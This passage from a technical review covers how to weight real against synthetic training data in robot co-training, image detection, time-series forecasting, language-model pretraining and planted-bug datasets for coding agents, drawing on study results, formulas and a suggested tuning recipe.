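To find the best weight, an engineer trains the model once for each candidate. The share of real data should shrink by a roughly constant factor from one candidate to the next, because going from 99% to 99.5% synthetic halves the weight on real data, while going from 50% to 50.5% hardly changes it. A reasonable set is 0%, 50%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99% synthetic. Every run needs the same number of updates, or the runs with more data will also get more training. The engineer should choose the weight using real samples that are in neither the training set nor the final test set.

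### Robots with 20 to 50 real demonstrations

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested co-training on a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid robot at a table. The arm moved objects from a counter to a sink or a cabinet, and closed a cabinet door. The humanoid moved a cup, put a milk carton on a shelf, and poured a ping-pong ball from a cup into a bowl. Human operators recorded 50 real demonstrations of each arm task and 20 of each humanoid task.

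The team used two kinds of simulated data. "Digital cousins" are simulated versions of the real tasks, with the same robot, goal, and kinds of object and furniture, but without an exact copy of the room. Software cut a few human-controlled simulated runs into segments, moved the segments to fit new object positions, and rejoined them. This produced 10,000 runs per arm task and 1,000 per humanoid task. The "prior" data were more general, with 60,000 runs of 20 kitchen tasks for the arm and 10,000 runs of 10 tabletop tasks for the humanoid, none designed around the real tasks.

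| Task | Real only | Real + cousins | Real + prior | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Close door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Shelve milk | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Pour ball | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 45% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

The paper prints an average of 76.8% for the prior data, but its six task scores average 73.5%.

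Using all the data raised the success rate by an average of 38 percentage points across the six tasks, or 27 points without the door task. The door gain was large partly because the team had collected only 50 real demonstrations. With 100, the policy trained only on real data succeeded 80% of the time instead of 10%. The team tested three saved versions of each policy in 10 to 36 trials each and reported the best score, so a difference of ten points on one task means little.

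The team swept the synthetic weight on the humanoid's cup task, using 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations (a synthetic share of 98%). A weight of 99% worked best, with 95% success. An even split did worse, and raising the weight to 99.5% and 99.9% lowered success to 60%. For the arm, they chose a weight of 90% without reporting a sweep, and digital cousins made up 99.5% of the demonstrations. Despite the similar weights, if all the runs are about equally long, each real run counted about 22 times as much as a simulated one for the arm, but only about half as much for the humanoid.

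The number of simulated runs also mattered. Cutting the cup simulations from 1,000 to 100 lowered success from 95% to 75%, and cutting the sink simulations from 10,000 to 500 lowered it from 67% to 53%. Simulations still helped as real data increased. On four humanoid tasks combined, the co-trained policy outperformed the real-only one throughout a range of 40 to 400 real demonstrations.

Simulation also helped the robots handle positions missing from the real data. The team kept only real demonstrations with the object near the edge of the work area, then tested the robots with the object in the middle. Digital cousins raised success from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100% for the humanoid. In SARI, however, the co-trained lamp robot never reached three of the unseen positions, possibly because those lamps stood in a separate row, whereas the middle of a work area lies between the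 recorded positions.

### What had to match reality

The simulated camera's view had to roughly match the real one. When the simulated camera was about 36 cm and 60 degrees away from the humanoid's real one, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%, and a similar mismatch lowered the arm's success on the sink task from 67% to 56%. An approximate match was enough, since the aligned simulation still lacked the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's camera.

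The behaviour in the added data also had to match the real task. In one task the humanoid had to pick up a Rubik's cube with its left hand, put it down, and move it to a basket with its right. Fifty real demonstrations gave 15% success, and adding 1,000 matching simulated ones raised this to 50%. Using 100 real demonstrations gave 30%. But when the team gave the prior data, which contained only one-handed tasks, a weight of 99%, the robot moved objects with one hand and almost never succeeded.

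Using a video generator to make the simulated cup runs look more real helped mainly when data were scarce. It raised success from 48% to 70% with 20 simulated runs, but with 1,000 runs success was 95% either way.

Tuning the simulator's physics made no difference on the cup task. But most of the tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, where small errors in friction or mass rarely change the right movement. Maddukuri and colleagues leave precise insertion to future work and warn that soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate. Their results therefore provide little evidence about contacts like the lamp switch.

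A small amount of real data can also supplement a policy that already works from simulation alone. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to move a plug out of a deep bin, using simulations set in a detailed reconstruction of the real room. One of its policies succeeded in 15 of 20 real trials when trained only on simulated data, and in 19 of 20 after co-training with a few human demonstrations, with the synthetic data weighted at slightly below 100%.

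### Sharing features while telling the sources apart

Sweeps show which weight works but not why. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reason inside the network. In the policies it studies, an encoder turns camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, called features, and a diffusion model turns the features into a movement.

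For a model that fits its training data perfectly, they derived how much the synthetic data influence each prediction. In simplified form, the influence is

w · q_s / (w · q_s + (1 − w) · q_r),

where q_s and q_r measure how densely the synthetic and real training samples lie around the current situation, as the encoder represents it. If w is 0.9 and the two densities are equal, the synthetic data have 90% of the influence. If the synthetic samples are a hundred times sparser there, they have about 8%. The encoder therefore affects the result as much as the chosen weight does.

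This leads to three cases. In the disjoint case, the encoder puts real and simulated situations far apart, so q_s is close to zero wherever the real robot works, and the policy learns nothing from simulation. In the overlapping case, the encoder puts them in exactly the same place, so the policy cannot distinguish them and switches inconsistently between the simulated and real movements. In the aligned case, matching situations lie close together but remain distinguishable, so the policy can learn the general movement from simulation and correct it for the real world.

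Lei and colleagues first tested this on a small artificial problem with about 30 "real" points and 3,000 simulated ones, controlling the distance between the two sources. That distance explained about half of the variation in error, and the weight given to the simulated points about a fifth. When the sources were disjoint or overlapping, changing the weight made almost no difference.

They then trained robot arms to fit a nut, hang up a mug and put a mug away, using 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. In some experiments they used a second simulator in place of the real world so that they could control the gap between simulation and reality. Their w is the weight on real data, so the figures here are converted to weights on synthetic data. In the simulated tests, the best synthetic weights were between 70% and 98.4%.

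Policies generally succeeded more often when their real and simulated features were closer together, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. A small classifier could still tell real features from simulated ones almost perfectly, so these policies were in the aligned case. Training the encoder to push the two sources apart lowered average success from 52% to 47%.

The strongest evidence that a policy also has to tell the sources apart comes from a test where two simulators looked alike but their objects differed in mass, friction and size. On two of the three tasks, the policy did worse than when the simulators also looked different. The correlation between closeness and success could turn negative. The policy could see little to indicate which physics applied, so it probably used movements suited to the wrong objects. Making a simulator look perfectly real could therefore hurt performance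 if its physics is still wrong.

To address this, the team gave the policy a label for the source of each sample and trained the remaining features to match across sources. They hid the label in 20% of cases, so the policy also learned to act without it. On the real robot, they averaged the predictions made with and without the label.

| Method, on the real robot | Best weight for each task | Average over three weights |
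|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | 28% |
| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Source label plus matched features | 70% | 54% |

The middle column is biased upward because the team picked the best weight using the same 30 trials that produced the score. The last column avoids this problem and still shows a gain of about 15 points. Neither the label alone nor matched features alone beat plain co-training at its best weight.

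### Fine-tuning compared with co-training

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning is better than co-training. In the largest comparison here, *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025) trained three kinds of image classifier on three pairs of real and synthetic datasets, at nine ratios from 10% to 90% synthetic. Averaged over ten runs, fine-tuning beat co-training in 69 of the 81 combinations. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 89, but 3 × 3 × 9 is 81.) The advantage grew with the synthetic share. For one network on small photographs, fine-tuning was about twice as accurate as co-training when 90% of the data were synthetic.

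The main exception was a convolutional network, which analyzes an image by combining small local patterns. Its synthetic training images were black-and-white sketches, and mixing was consistently better. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the sketches taught the network's first layers to detect only stark edges, and that later training on photographs could not undo this.

Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, found a smaller advantage for fine-tuning. They trained a detector to find warehouse pallets, using 16 to 160 photographs and 50 to 500 rendered images. Fine-tuning usually beat mixing, but the differences were sometimes no larger than the variation between runs, and each of the two test sets had only 20 images.

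By contrast, Lei and colleagues found that co-training did better than fine-tuning, with success rates of 92.5%, 49.5% and 26% on their three tasks, compared with 77%, 21.5% and 22.5%. The target was apparently the second simulator rather than the real robot.

The studies probably disagree because they compared fine-tuning with different baselines. Wachter and colleagues pooled their real and synthetic data, and Bay and colleagues seem to have done the same. With 16 photographs and 500 rendered images, pooling gives the synthetic data 97% of the weight, however poor they are. The synthetic images in one of Wachter and colleagues' datasets were so poor that networks trained on them alone reached only 13% to 14% accuracy on ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Fine-tuning drops the synthetic data in its second stage. Lei and colleagues tried a range of weights, so their co-training had already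 avoided the worst mixtures.

Fine-tuning is therefore a good replacement for careless pooling, but there is only weak evidence that it beats well-weighted co-training. It also loses some of what the model learned from simulation, as Li and Zou's formula predicts. This loss does more harm when the real data cover only a few situations, as is typical of robot demonstrations.

### Sweeps on plants and rural roads

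The canola study tested the ratio of synthetic to real images in the most detail. It trained a network to count the branches of canola plants, using 400 real photographs and up to 29 synthetic images for each. With real data alone, the average error was 1.069 branches. The error fell to 0.988 at seven synthetic images per real one and stayed below 1.02 up to about 18. Beyond about 22, it was higher than with real data alone.

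A later experiment in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* shows that this limit is not fixed. The plant simulator did not produce branch counts at their real frequencies. When the researchers picked synthetic images whose counts followed a smoothed version of the real distribution, 45 synthetic images per real one gave an error of 0.912, better than any ratio in the sweep. With equal numbers of images for every count, the error was 1.700. The match was slightly closer than it should have been, because the researchers calculated the real distribution from all 788 photographs, including the test images. A further doubling of the synthetic images raised the error to 1.211 even with closely matched counts, so there was still a limit.

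Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, started with much more real data. They labelled 4,200 images of village streets and county roads, then added 2,100 or 4,200 rendered images and trained 13 detectors on each mixture. They report in their abstract that the smaller addition improves detection. The best detector improved from 73.3 to 75.8 out of 100, but only 5 of the 13 improved, and the average fell slightly, from 70.0 to 69.5. With 4,200 rendered images, only one detector improved, marginally, and the average fell to 66.9.

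Among the 12 YOLO detectors, the four medium-sized ones gained about one point on average from the smaller addition, while the small and very small ones lost between half a point and one point. Larger networks may have more room to learn the rendered images without forgetting the real ones. But RT-DETR-L, the biggest detector in the study, has a different design and lost 4.4 points, so size alone does not explain the results.

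The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues trained the real-only models on a laptop and the mixed ones on a server. They also included rendered images in the validation sets. They do not report repeated runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

### Replacing real data at a fixed total

The canola and rural-road studies added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones. A different question is what happens when the total stays the same and each synthetic sample takes the place of a real one. In the averaging model, a set of N samples with m synthetic ones among them is worth

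(N − m) + m / (1 + m · b²/s²)

real samples, where b is the bias and s² is the variance of a single sample. The second term can never exceed m, so replacing real samples never helps. For example, with b²/s² = 0.01, adding 500 synthetic samples to 1,000 real ones is worth 83 extra real samples, but replacing 500 of the 1,000 leaves the equivalent of 583. Replacement can improve a trained model only if the synthetic data contain something that the real data lack.

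Wachter and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed, and accuracy rose each time they increased the proportion of real data. The first 10% brought the largest improvement.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) produced much better synthetic images in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*. They rebuilt recorded drives inside a digital twin (a detailed simulated copy) of two urban districts in South Korea, placing simulated vehicles where the real ones had been. They then trained an image generator to turn each rendering into the matching photograph. A detector trained on the raw renderings scored 6.9 out of 100 on real images. One trained on the converted renderings scored 33.9, and one trained on the real photographs scored 37.6.

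Replacing a tenth of the real frames with synthetic ones left the score unchanged at 37.7, and replacing half lowered it to 36.1. Adding the synthetic frames to the full real set raised the score to 38.6. That run made half as many passes through the data to allow for the larger set.

The team then asked whether synthetic scenes of a district could replace real recordings made there. The table shows the scores of two other detectors on real images of the target districts.

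| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 real frames from the target districts | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| 47,000 real frames from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| 52,000 synthetic frames of the target districts | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real frames from elsewhere + synthetic frames | 51.0 | 55.8 |

The last mixture gave better results than the real recordings from the target districts, though it had about four times as many frames. Its real frames, recorded elsewhere, supplied true camera images, and its synthetic frames supplied the local roads and buildings. Semi-synthetic datasets are meant to combine the two sources in this way.

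However, the detectors could be trained without the target photographs only because the image generator had already learned from them. The rebuilt drives also used the labelled positions of real vehicles. A company entering a new district would therefore still have to record and label some drives there. After that, it could record and label less, because 28,000 of the synthetic frames came from simulated drives with no real counterpart. Detectors trained on those frames alone scored only 29.4 and 34.4.

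Mixing has also been tested outside robotics and vision, in forecasting. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict time series, such as energy use or sales, with the training set fixed at a million windows of data. The synthetic windows came in equal shares from 11 generators. For Moirai-Small, replacing a quarter of the real windows with synthetic ones cut the error from 0.830 to 0.685. For Chronos-T5-Mini, the best mixture was half synthetic, but its error of 0.772 was only slightly below the 0.779 with real data alone.

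Replacement helped Moirai-Small even though it had plenty of real data. Long real series were unevenly spread across subjects, so the generators may have supplied patterns that the real collection lacked. The generators also ranked differently for the two models. One was the second best of the 11 for Moirai-Small and the worst for Chronos-T5-Mini.

### Why the best mixtures differ

| Study | Real data | Best synthetic weight | Total size |
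|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues, cup task | 20 demonstrations | 99% | Grows |
| Lei and colleagues, real robot, plain co-training | 50 demonstrations | 90–98% | Grows |
| Canola counting, ratio sweep | 400 images | 88% | Grows |
| Zhu and colleagues, average of 13 detectors | 4,200 images | 0% | Grows |
| Lim and colleagues, replacement test | Up to 24,000 frames | 0–10% | Fixed |
| Nagpal and colleagues | Up to 1 million windows | 25–50% | Fixed |

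The best weight on simulated data mostly falls as the amount of real data rises, which agrees with the averaging formula. Samples are not directly comparable across these fields, because one robot demonstration contains many images and movements, though these all come from one run and are much alike.

The kind of gap matters as well as its size. Choosing different images could fix the wrong branch counts in the canola images, and moving the simulated camera could fix the wrong camera angle. Both corrections made more synthetic data useful. But changing the weight cannot fix one-handed demonstrations of a two-handed task.

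The best share of synthetic data also depends on the model's design, as the time-series models and the 13 detectors show. Within the YOLO family, larger models seem to tolerate synthetic data better, but there is too little evidence for a general rule. The best share is lower when the total number of samples is fixed, because each synthetic sample then replaces a real one. A ratio from a study that added synthetic data without removing real data is therefore too high for a project that has to choose between buying real samples and generating synthetic ones.

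### A starting recipe

An engineer should first train a baseline on real data alone, with well-tuned regularisation and augmentation. For images, ten synthetic samples per real one is a reasonable start. For robots with a few dozen demonstrations, the studies above used 50 to 200 simulated runs per real one. The next step is to keep the synthetic set fixed and try a range of weights for it.

Lei and colleagues give a rule for narrowing the sweep when there are more than five times as many synthetic samples as real ones. In terms of the synthetic weight, it is to search between

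1 − √(n/m) and m/(n + m).

With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, the rule gives simulated data a weight of 87% to 98.4%, and with 400 real and 4,000 synthetic images it gives 68% to 91%. The upper end is the same as pooling. The rule is only a guide, since the best weight on Maddukuri and colleagues' cup task was just above its range, and some of Lei and colleagues' own best weights were as low as 70%. Lei and colleagues advise putting more weight on real data if the gap between simulated and real data is large. The sweep should also include a model trained on synthetic data and then fine-tuned on real data, with the length of the synthetic stage chosen on real validation data.

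With thousands of varied real samples, the sweep should include low weights such as 10% and 25%. The engineer should repeat the sweep for each new model and whenever the real dataset grows substantially. If performance hardly changes with the weight, the sources may be disjoint or overlapping, and it is better to check the camera view and the labels, or to tell the model which source each sample came from.

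If raising the weight makes results worse in one region and better in others, no single weight suits them all. None of these studies set a separate w for each region, but batch sampling makes it easy to do so. For the lamp, the simulated approaches would get a high weight and the simulated presses a weight of zero.

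## Mixing human-written and generated text for language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, across billions or trillions of tokens. Prose can't be simulated from physical laws, so the synthetic text comes from another language model, the generator. An engineer can correct the friction setting in a driving simulator, but a generator has no such setting. It has only patterns from its own training text, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

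Engineers use generators in three main ways. In rephrasing, the generator rewrites a web page in cleaner prose. For textbook-style text, it writes a passage from little more than a topic. It can also turn a document into another format, such as questions with answers, a table, or a maths problem with a worked solution.

Rephrased and reformatted text is grounded, meaning each piece derives from a real document. It is the counterpart of a composite sample, because the facts come from the document and the wording from the generator. For example, a sentence saying that the American military developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s can become a question about the method's origin and its answer.

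A generator that rewrites a whole document can damage the real content, whereas adding a simulated car to a street scan leaves the visible scanned points unchanged. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, asked a generator with 1 billion parameters to reformat 1,000 web documents. Only 34.8% of its outputs were faithful to the source, and 57% contained a wrong or unsupported answer. After they trained the generator with a reward for faithfulness, the faithful share rose to 96.1%. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so this figure is probably too high. In an independent check, the improvement was smaller, with the share of outputs that kept more than 80% of the names in the source rising from 62% to 76%.

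### Obscure facts and ordinary language

Obscure facts are especially hard to synthesise. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion generated tokens that draws its facts from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. The team asked a model trained on SYNTH about 500 subjects from those articles. It declined to answer for 20% of them, and 82% of the claims that could be checked against Wikipedia were correct. For 600 subjects outside the corpus, it declined 67% of the time, and only 62% of its checkable claims were correct. OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters trained on about 100 times as many tokens, mostly from the web, declined only 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

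Generated text can't reliably add facts that its sources lack, because a generator that goes beyond its sources often invents facts. Language models therefore need real documents to learn rare knowledge, either as training text or as material for rewriting.

The other region is ordinary language in all its variety. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in equal amounts of text and found more in real web pages than in any of four kinds of generated text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* also found a slightly narrower vocabulary in generated text. Models in that study did badly on words that were common in the test texts but rare in their training data, such as the Danish word "hvor". Raw web text had the widest vocabulary but didn't produce the best model, so variety is only part of what makes text useful.

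Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used generators to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, FAQs and maths problems. A model trained on half tables and half real pages scored 18.7 points higher on a reading comprehension test than one trained only on a strong collection of real pages. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 7.7, against 9.3 for the model trained only on real pages. Models trained only on rewritten text did even worse on tests of everyday understanding, and adding real pages recovered much of the loss.

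Generators also produce repetitive text. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths problems from each of two generators of the same size. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared three times. Across all four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 on average, against 14.5 for models trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers credit the greater variety, though SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text, which may have helped.

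### Five results that seem to disagree

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared more than 1,000 models. At the larger token budgets, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

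The speed-up sounds larger than the gain in loss, because loss falls very slowly as data grows. The study fits it with the formula

L(D) = E + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and B and β describe how fast the rest disappears. As an invented example, let D be in billions, with E = 2, B = 1.5 and β = 0.3. The loss is then 2.19 after 1,000 billion tokens. A mixture that lowers E by 0.19 reaches the same loss after only 100 billion tokens. At equal budgets its loss is about 9% lower, so a tenfold speed-up and a 9% gain describe the same result.

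A finer search found that the best share of clean rephrased text was about 30%, though it tested no shares between 20% and 50%. For textbook-style text, the best share was below 5% for small models and budgets, and rose with scale.

Niklaus and colleagues also mixed rewritten pages with real ones, but their best synthetic share was much higher. They tried synthetic shares from 10% to 90%, and every mixture scored higher than the 13.8 from real pages alone. The best score was 16.8, at synthetic shares of 60% to 80%.

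In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on human-written examples of five tasks, including maths and coding. Each model then generated more examples, which replaced up to half of the human-written ones without filtering. With 20% synthetic examples, scores on each task fell by about one point. At 30%, the maths score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model fell from 24.1% to 19.3%, and at 50% it fell to 14.2%.

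These thresholds are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the maths score for the same model and 30% share is 23.8%, which would be almost no loss. The paper's formula for the safe share yields about 16% for the largest model, but the text puts that model's limit at 27%.

*It's All Training* reports the most favourable result for synthetic data. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. The paper describes the other two as web models, but one was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on a collection of educational PDFs.

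In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) continued training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens that included real web text, question-and-answer versions of it, or both. The average scores were almost the same: 44.0% with real text, 44.1% with the question-and-answer versions and 43.9% with both. The model had already been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens containing both kinds of text, so the extra training added less than 1% to that total. All three runs also included the same maths data, which probably produced most of their improvement over the starting score of 37.3%. The result shows that the choice matters little this late in training, but it is weak evidence about pretraining from scratch.

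| Study | Model trained | Training text | Writer of the synthetic text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data* | 100 million to 3 billion parameters, from scratch | Up to 200 billion tokens | A 7-billion-parameter generator | Loss on human-written text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion, from scratch | 21 billion tokens | Mostly generators of 1 to 2 billion parameters | 12 benchmarks, mostly questions |
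| Du and colleagues | 410 million to 12 billion, already pretrained | Small task datasets | The model itself | Five tasks |
| *It's All Training* | 600 million, from scratch | About 158 billion tokens | Mainly 12-billion-parameter generators that had learned from a larger model | 30 question-answering tasks |
| Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion, already pretrained | 10 billion tokens | A generator working from the same web documents | Six benchmarks |

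### The effect of the generator

Du and colleagues trained models on the models' own output. After fine-tuning, the 6.9-billion-parameter model solved only about a quarter of the maths test problems, so many of the solutions it wrote were probably wrong. The other four studies used a separate generator, which in most cases based its text on real documents.

Yu and Xiong limited a 400-million-parameter model to 800 million real tokens, a tenth of what it needed. Repeating those tokens gave an average accuracy of 46.8%, compared with 51.2% for unlimited fresh text. Adding text from their trained generator recovered 79% of the difference. The same generator without that training, working from the same instructions, recovered 39%, as did a generator trained without the reward for faithfulness.

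The generator's size seems to matter much less. Niklaus and colleagues got their best maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. A 270-million-parameter version was too weak, and the 27-billion one was slightly worse for most of the models they trained. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better. Smaller generators use much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, while Nguyen and colleagues used about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter generator.

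The benefit of a larger generator also depends on the format of the generated text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter model the contents of a small set of documents. Moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter generator improved results by 4.5% on average when the generator rewrote the documents, but by only 0.1% when it wrote questions about them.

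A generator can also add knowledge from its own training. Nguyen and colleagues let theirs fill gaps in thin web pages, so some of the benefit may come from the far larger body of text it was trained on. Similarly, the image generator in the brain-scan experiment had been trained on other real scans. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) avoids much of this by having a model generate its own extra pretraining text from a fixed human corpus, instead of using an existing instruction-trained model as the generator. His models improved, which suggests that imported knowledge is not the only source of gains.

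It is unclear whether larger models tolerate more synthetic text. With 30% synthetic data, Du and colleagues' smallest model lost 38% of its maths accuracy and their largest lost 16%, but the largest lost more in percentage points (4.5 against 3.1). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that larger models did slightly worse with two-thirds rephrased text than with one-third.

### Replacing real tokens at a fixed budget

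All five studies kept the amount of training roughly equal across the mixtures they compared, so differences in the token budget cannot explain the disagreement. Because each synthetic token replaced a real one, the gains must come from something the real text lacked.

The real text may have been of poor quality. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by replacing half of each of three web collections with tutorials generated from the same collection.

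| Web collection | Real text only | Half replaced by tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pages | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| High-quality pages | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| DCLM, the strongest collection | 13.8 | 13.7 |

The tutorials added 2.5 points to the high-quality pages and nothing to DCLM, so the gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used unfiltered web pages as its natural text, and its 5- to 10-fold speed-up would probably shrink against a carefully filtered collection. But better real text doesn't always remove the benefit. Niklaus and colleagues' tables and maths problems, mixed with high-quality pages, beat DCLM alone.

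Comparing models at equal token budgets is fair per training token, but it also leaves out the computing used to generate the data. Training the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model took 843 GPU-hours, and its share of producing the corpus took another 1,536. That total is more than twice what either rival model used, at about 945 and 1,019 GPU-hours. It also excludes about 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training the generators. The computing for generation, per model, falls as more models reuse the corpus.

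### When real text runs out

Real text can run out because filters discard most of the web. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this shortage by training each model on only the best 10% of a fixed pool of pages, repeated four times. They then had a generator rewrite every page in the pool, kept the best 10% of the rewrites, and trained on equal amounts of real and rewritten text. About 82% of the rewrites they kept came from pages that the filter for real text had rejected.

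The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Within each column, every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pages, repeated | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Rewritten pages only | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
| Equal amounts of both | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Twice as many real pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

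The mixture was better than doubling the supply of real pages for the smallest and largest models. It was slightly worse for the middle model until the team changed it to 60% real and 40% rewritten pages, which scored 37.5. Rewritten pages alone were worse than repeated real pages at both sizes tested.

Yu and Xiong went further, giving each model between 5% and 15% of the real tokens it needed. Their system, SynPro, trains the model on real and generated text until its loss on a reference set stops improving. It then retrains the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and usefulness to the current model. The new generator rewrites the same documents, and training continues. With 4 billion real tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% on nine tests, compared with 54.5% for a model trained by repeating the real text and 57.8% for one trained on fresh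 real text throughout. But the model trained on fresh text scored higher on HellaSwag, 56.5% to 53.9%, so SynPro had not reproduced all the variety of ordinary language.

Han and colleagues started from a very small collection, 265 stories totaling about 1.6 million tokens, and generated up to 700 million tokens from it. Training on only questions or only rewritten documents stopped helping after a while, but an equal mixture of the two kept improving the model, which eventually answered 67% of questions about the stories correctly. This was slightly better than a model without this training that could look up passages while answering. They also kept some ordinary web text in the training mixture.

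A shortage of real text explains why synthetic text is so valuable in these three studies, but it doesn't explain the five conflicting results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and Niklaus and colleagues both found gains despite having plenty of real pages. *It's All Training* provides a direct test, since one rival model trained on its Wikipedia text about 17 times and the other trained on its PDFs only slightly more than once. SYNTH beat both by about the same margin, so repetition can't be the main reason for its lead.

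### Benchmarks made of questions

Most language-model benchmarks consist of questions, as does much synthetic text, and this similarity can inflate scores. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons at 3 billion parameters, a model trained on web pages followed by generated questions scored 38.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. A model trained on ordinary pages scored 25.1%. Their averages over the 22 tasks were almost the same, at 36.3 and 36.2. MMLU alone would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of the questions.

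Different evaluation methods probably account for part of the gap between the best shares of generated text in the two studies, 30% in one and 60% to 80% in the other. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which found the lower share, measured how well models predict human-written text, which favours training on human-written text. Niklaus and colleagues mostly used question benchmarks, which favour question-like formats. This explanation is untested because the studies also used different real pages and generators, and neither scored its models both ways. An engineer choosing a mixture should use both kinds of measure.

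The format advantage is harder to judge for SYNTH. Its text consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, while the two rival models could not give a valid multiple-choice answer after pretraining. The team therefore trained both on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. They still trailed the SYNTH model by 16 to 17 points, and the gap hardly changed when the team left MMLU out of the average. The paper concludes that format isn't the whole explanation. That is plausible, particularly given the gap on open-ended tasks, but the rival models still saw far less question-and-answer text than the SYNTH model did in pretraining.

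Practice with questions may also teach a useful skill. When Han and colleagues mixed rewritten stories with questions about unrelated medical records, the model learned the stories better than from the rewritten stories alone. The medical questions contained no facts about the stories, so they must have taught the model something about retrieving and using what it had read. Questions about the stories worked even better. A higher score on a question benchmark can therefore reflect a real skill as well as familiarity with the format.

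### Planted bugs in real code

Coding agents are language models that read a software project, edit its files and run its tests. To learn to fix bugs, they need many broken projects with a reliable way to check each repair. Real examples come from a project's history, where a user reported a fault and a developer fixed it. For each example, an engineer or a script must rebuild the old version of the software and get its tests running, and many old versions no longer run.

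Planting bugs avoids most of this work. A program or a language model changes the code of a working project until at least one test fails. The resulting sample combines a real project and real tests with a synthetic fault. One setup can be reused for hundreds of faults, and the original code provides a known correct repair. *SWE-smith* (2025) built about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects this way. Some of its bugs come from simple rules, such as reversing a comparison, and others from a language model that rewrites a function. An agent trained on these tasks solved about 40% of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of natural bugs, so at least some of the skill carries over.

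A false sentence in a rewritten web page can go unnoticed, but tests usually catch a failed repair of a planted bug. The larger problem is that planted bugs differ from natural ones. A planted bug breaks an existing test by design, whereas a natural bug often reaches users because no existing test caught it. Planted bugs also tend to be small changes to code that was once correct, so undoing the change repairs them. A natural bug may come from a case that the developer never considered, and its repair may require new code in several files. Users' descriptions of natural bugs can also be vague or blame the wrong part of the program.

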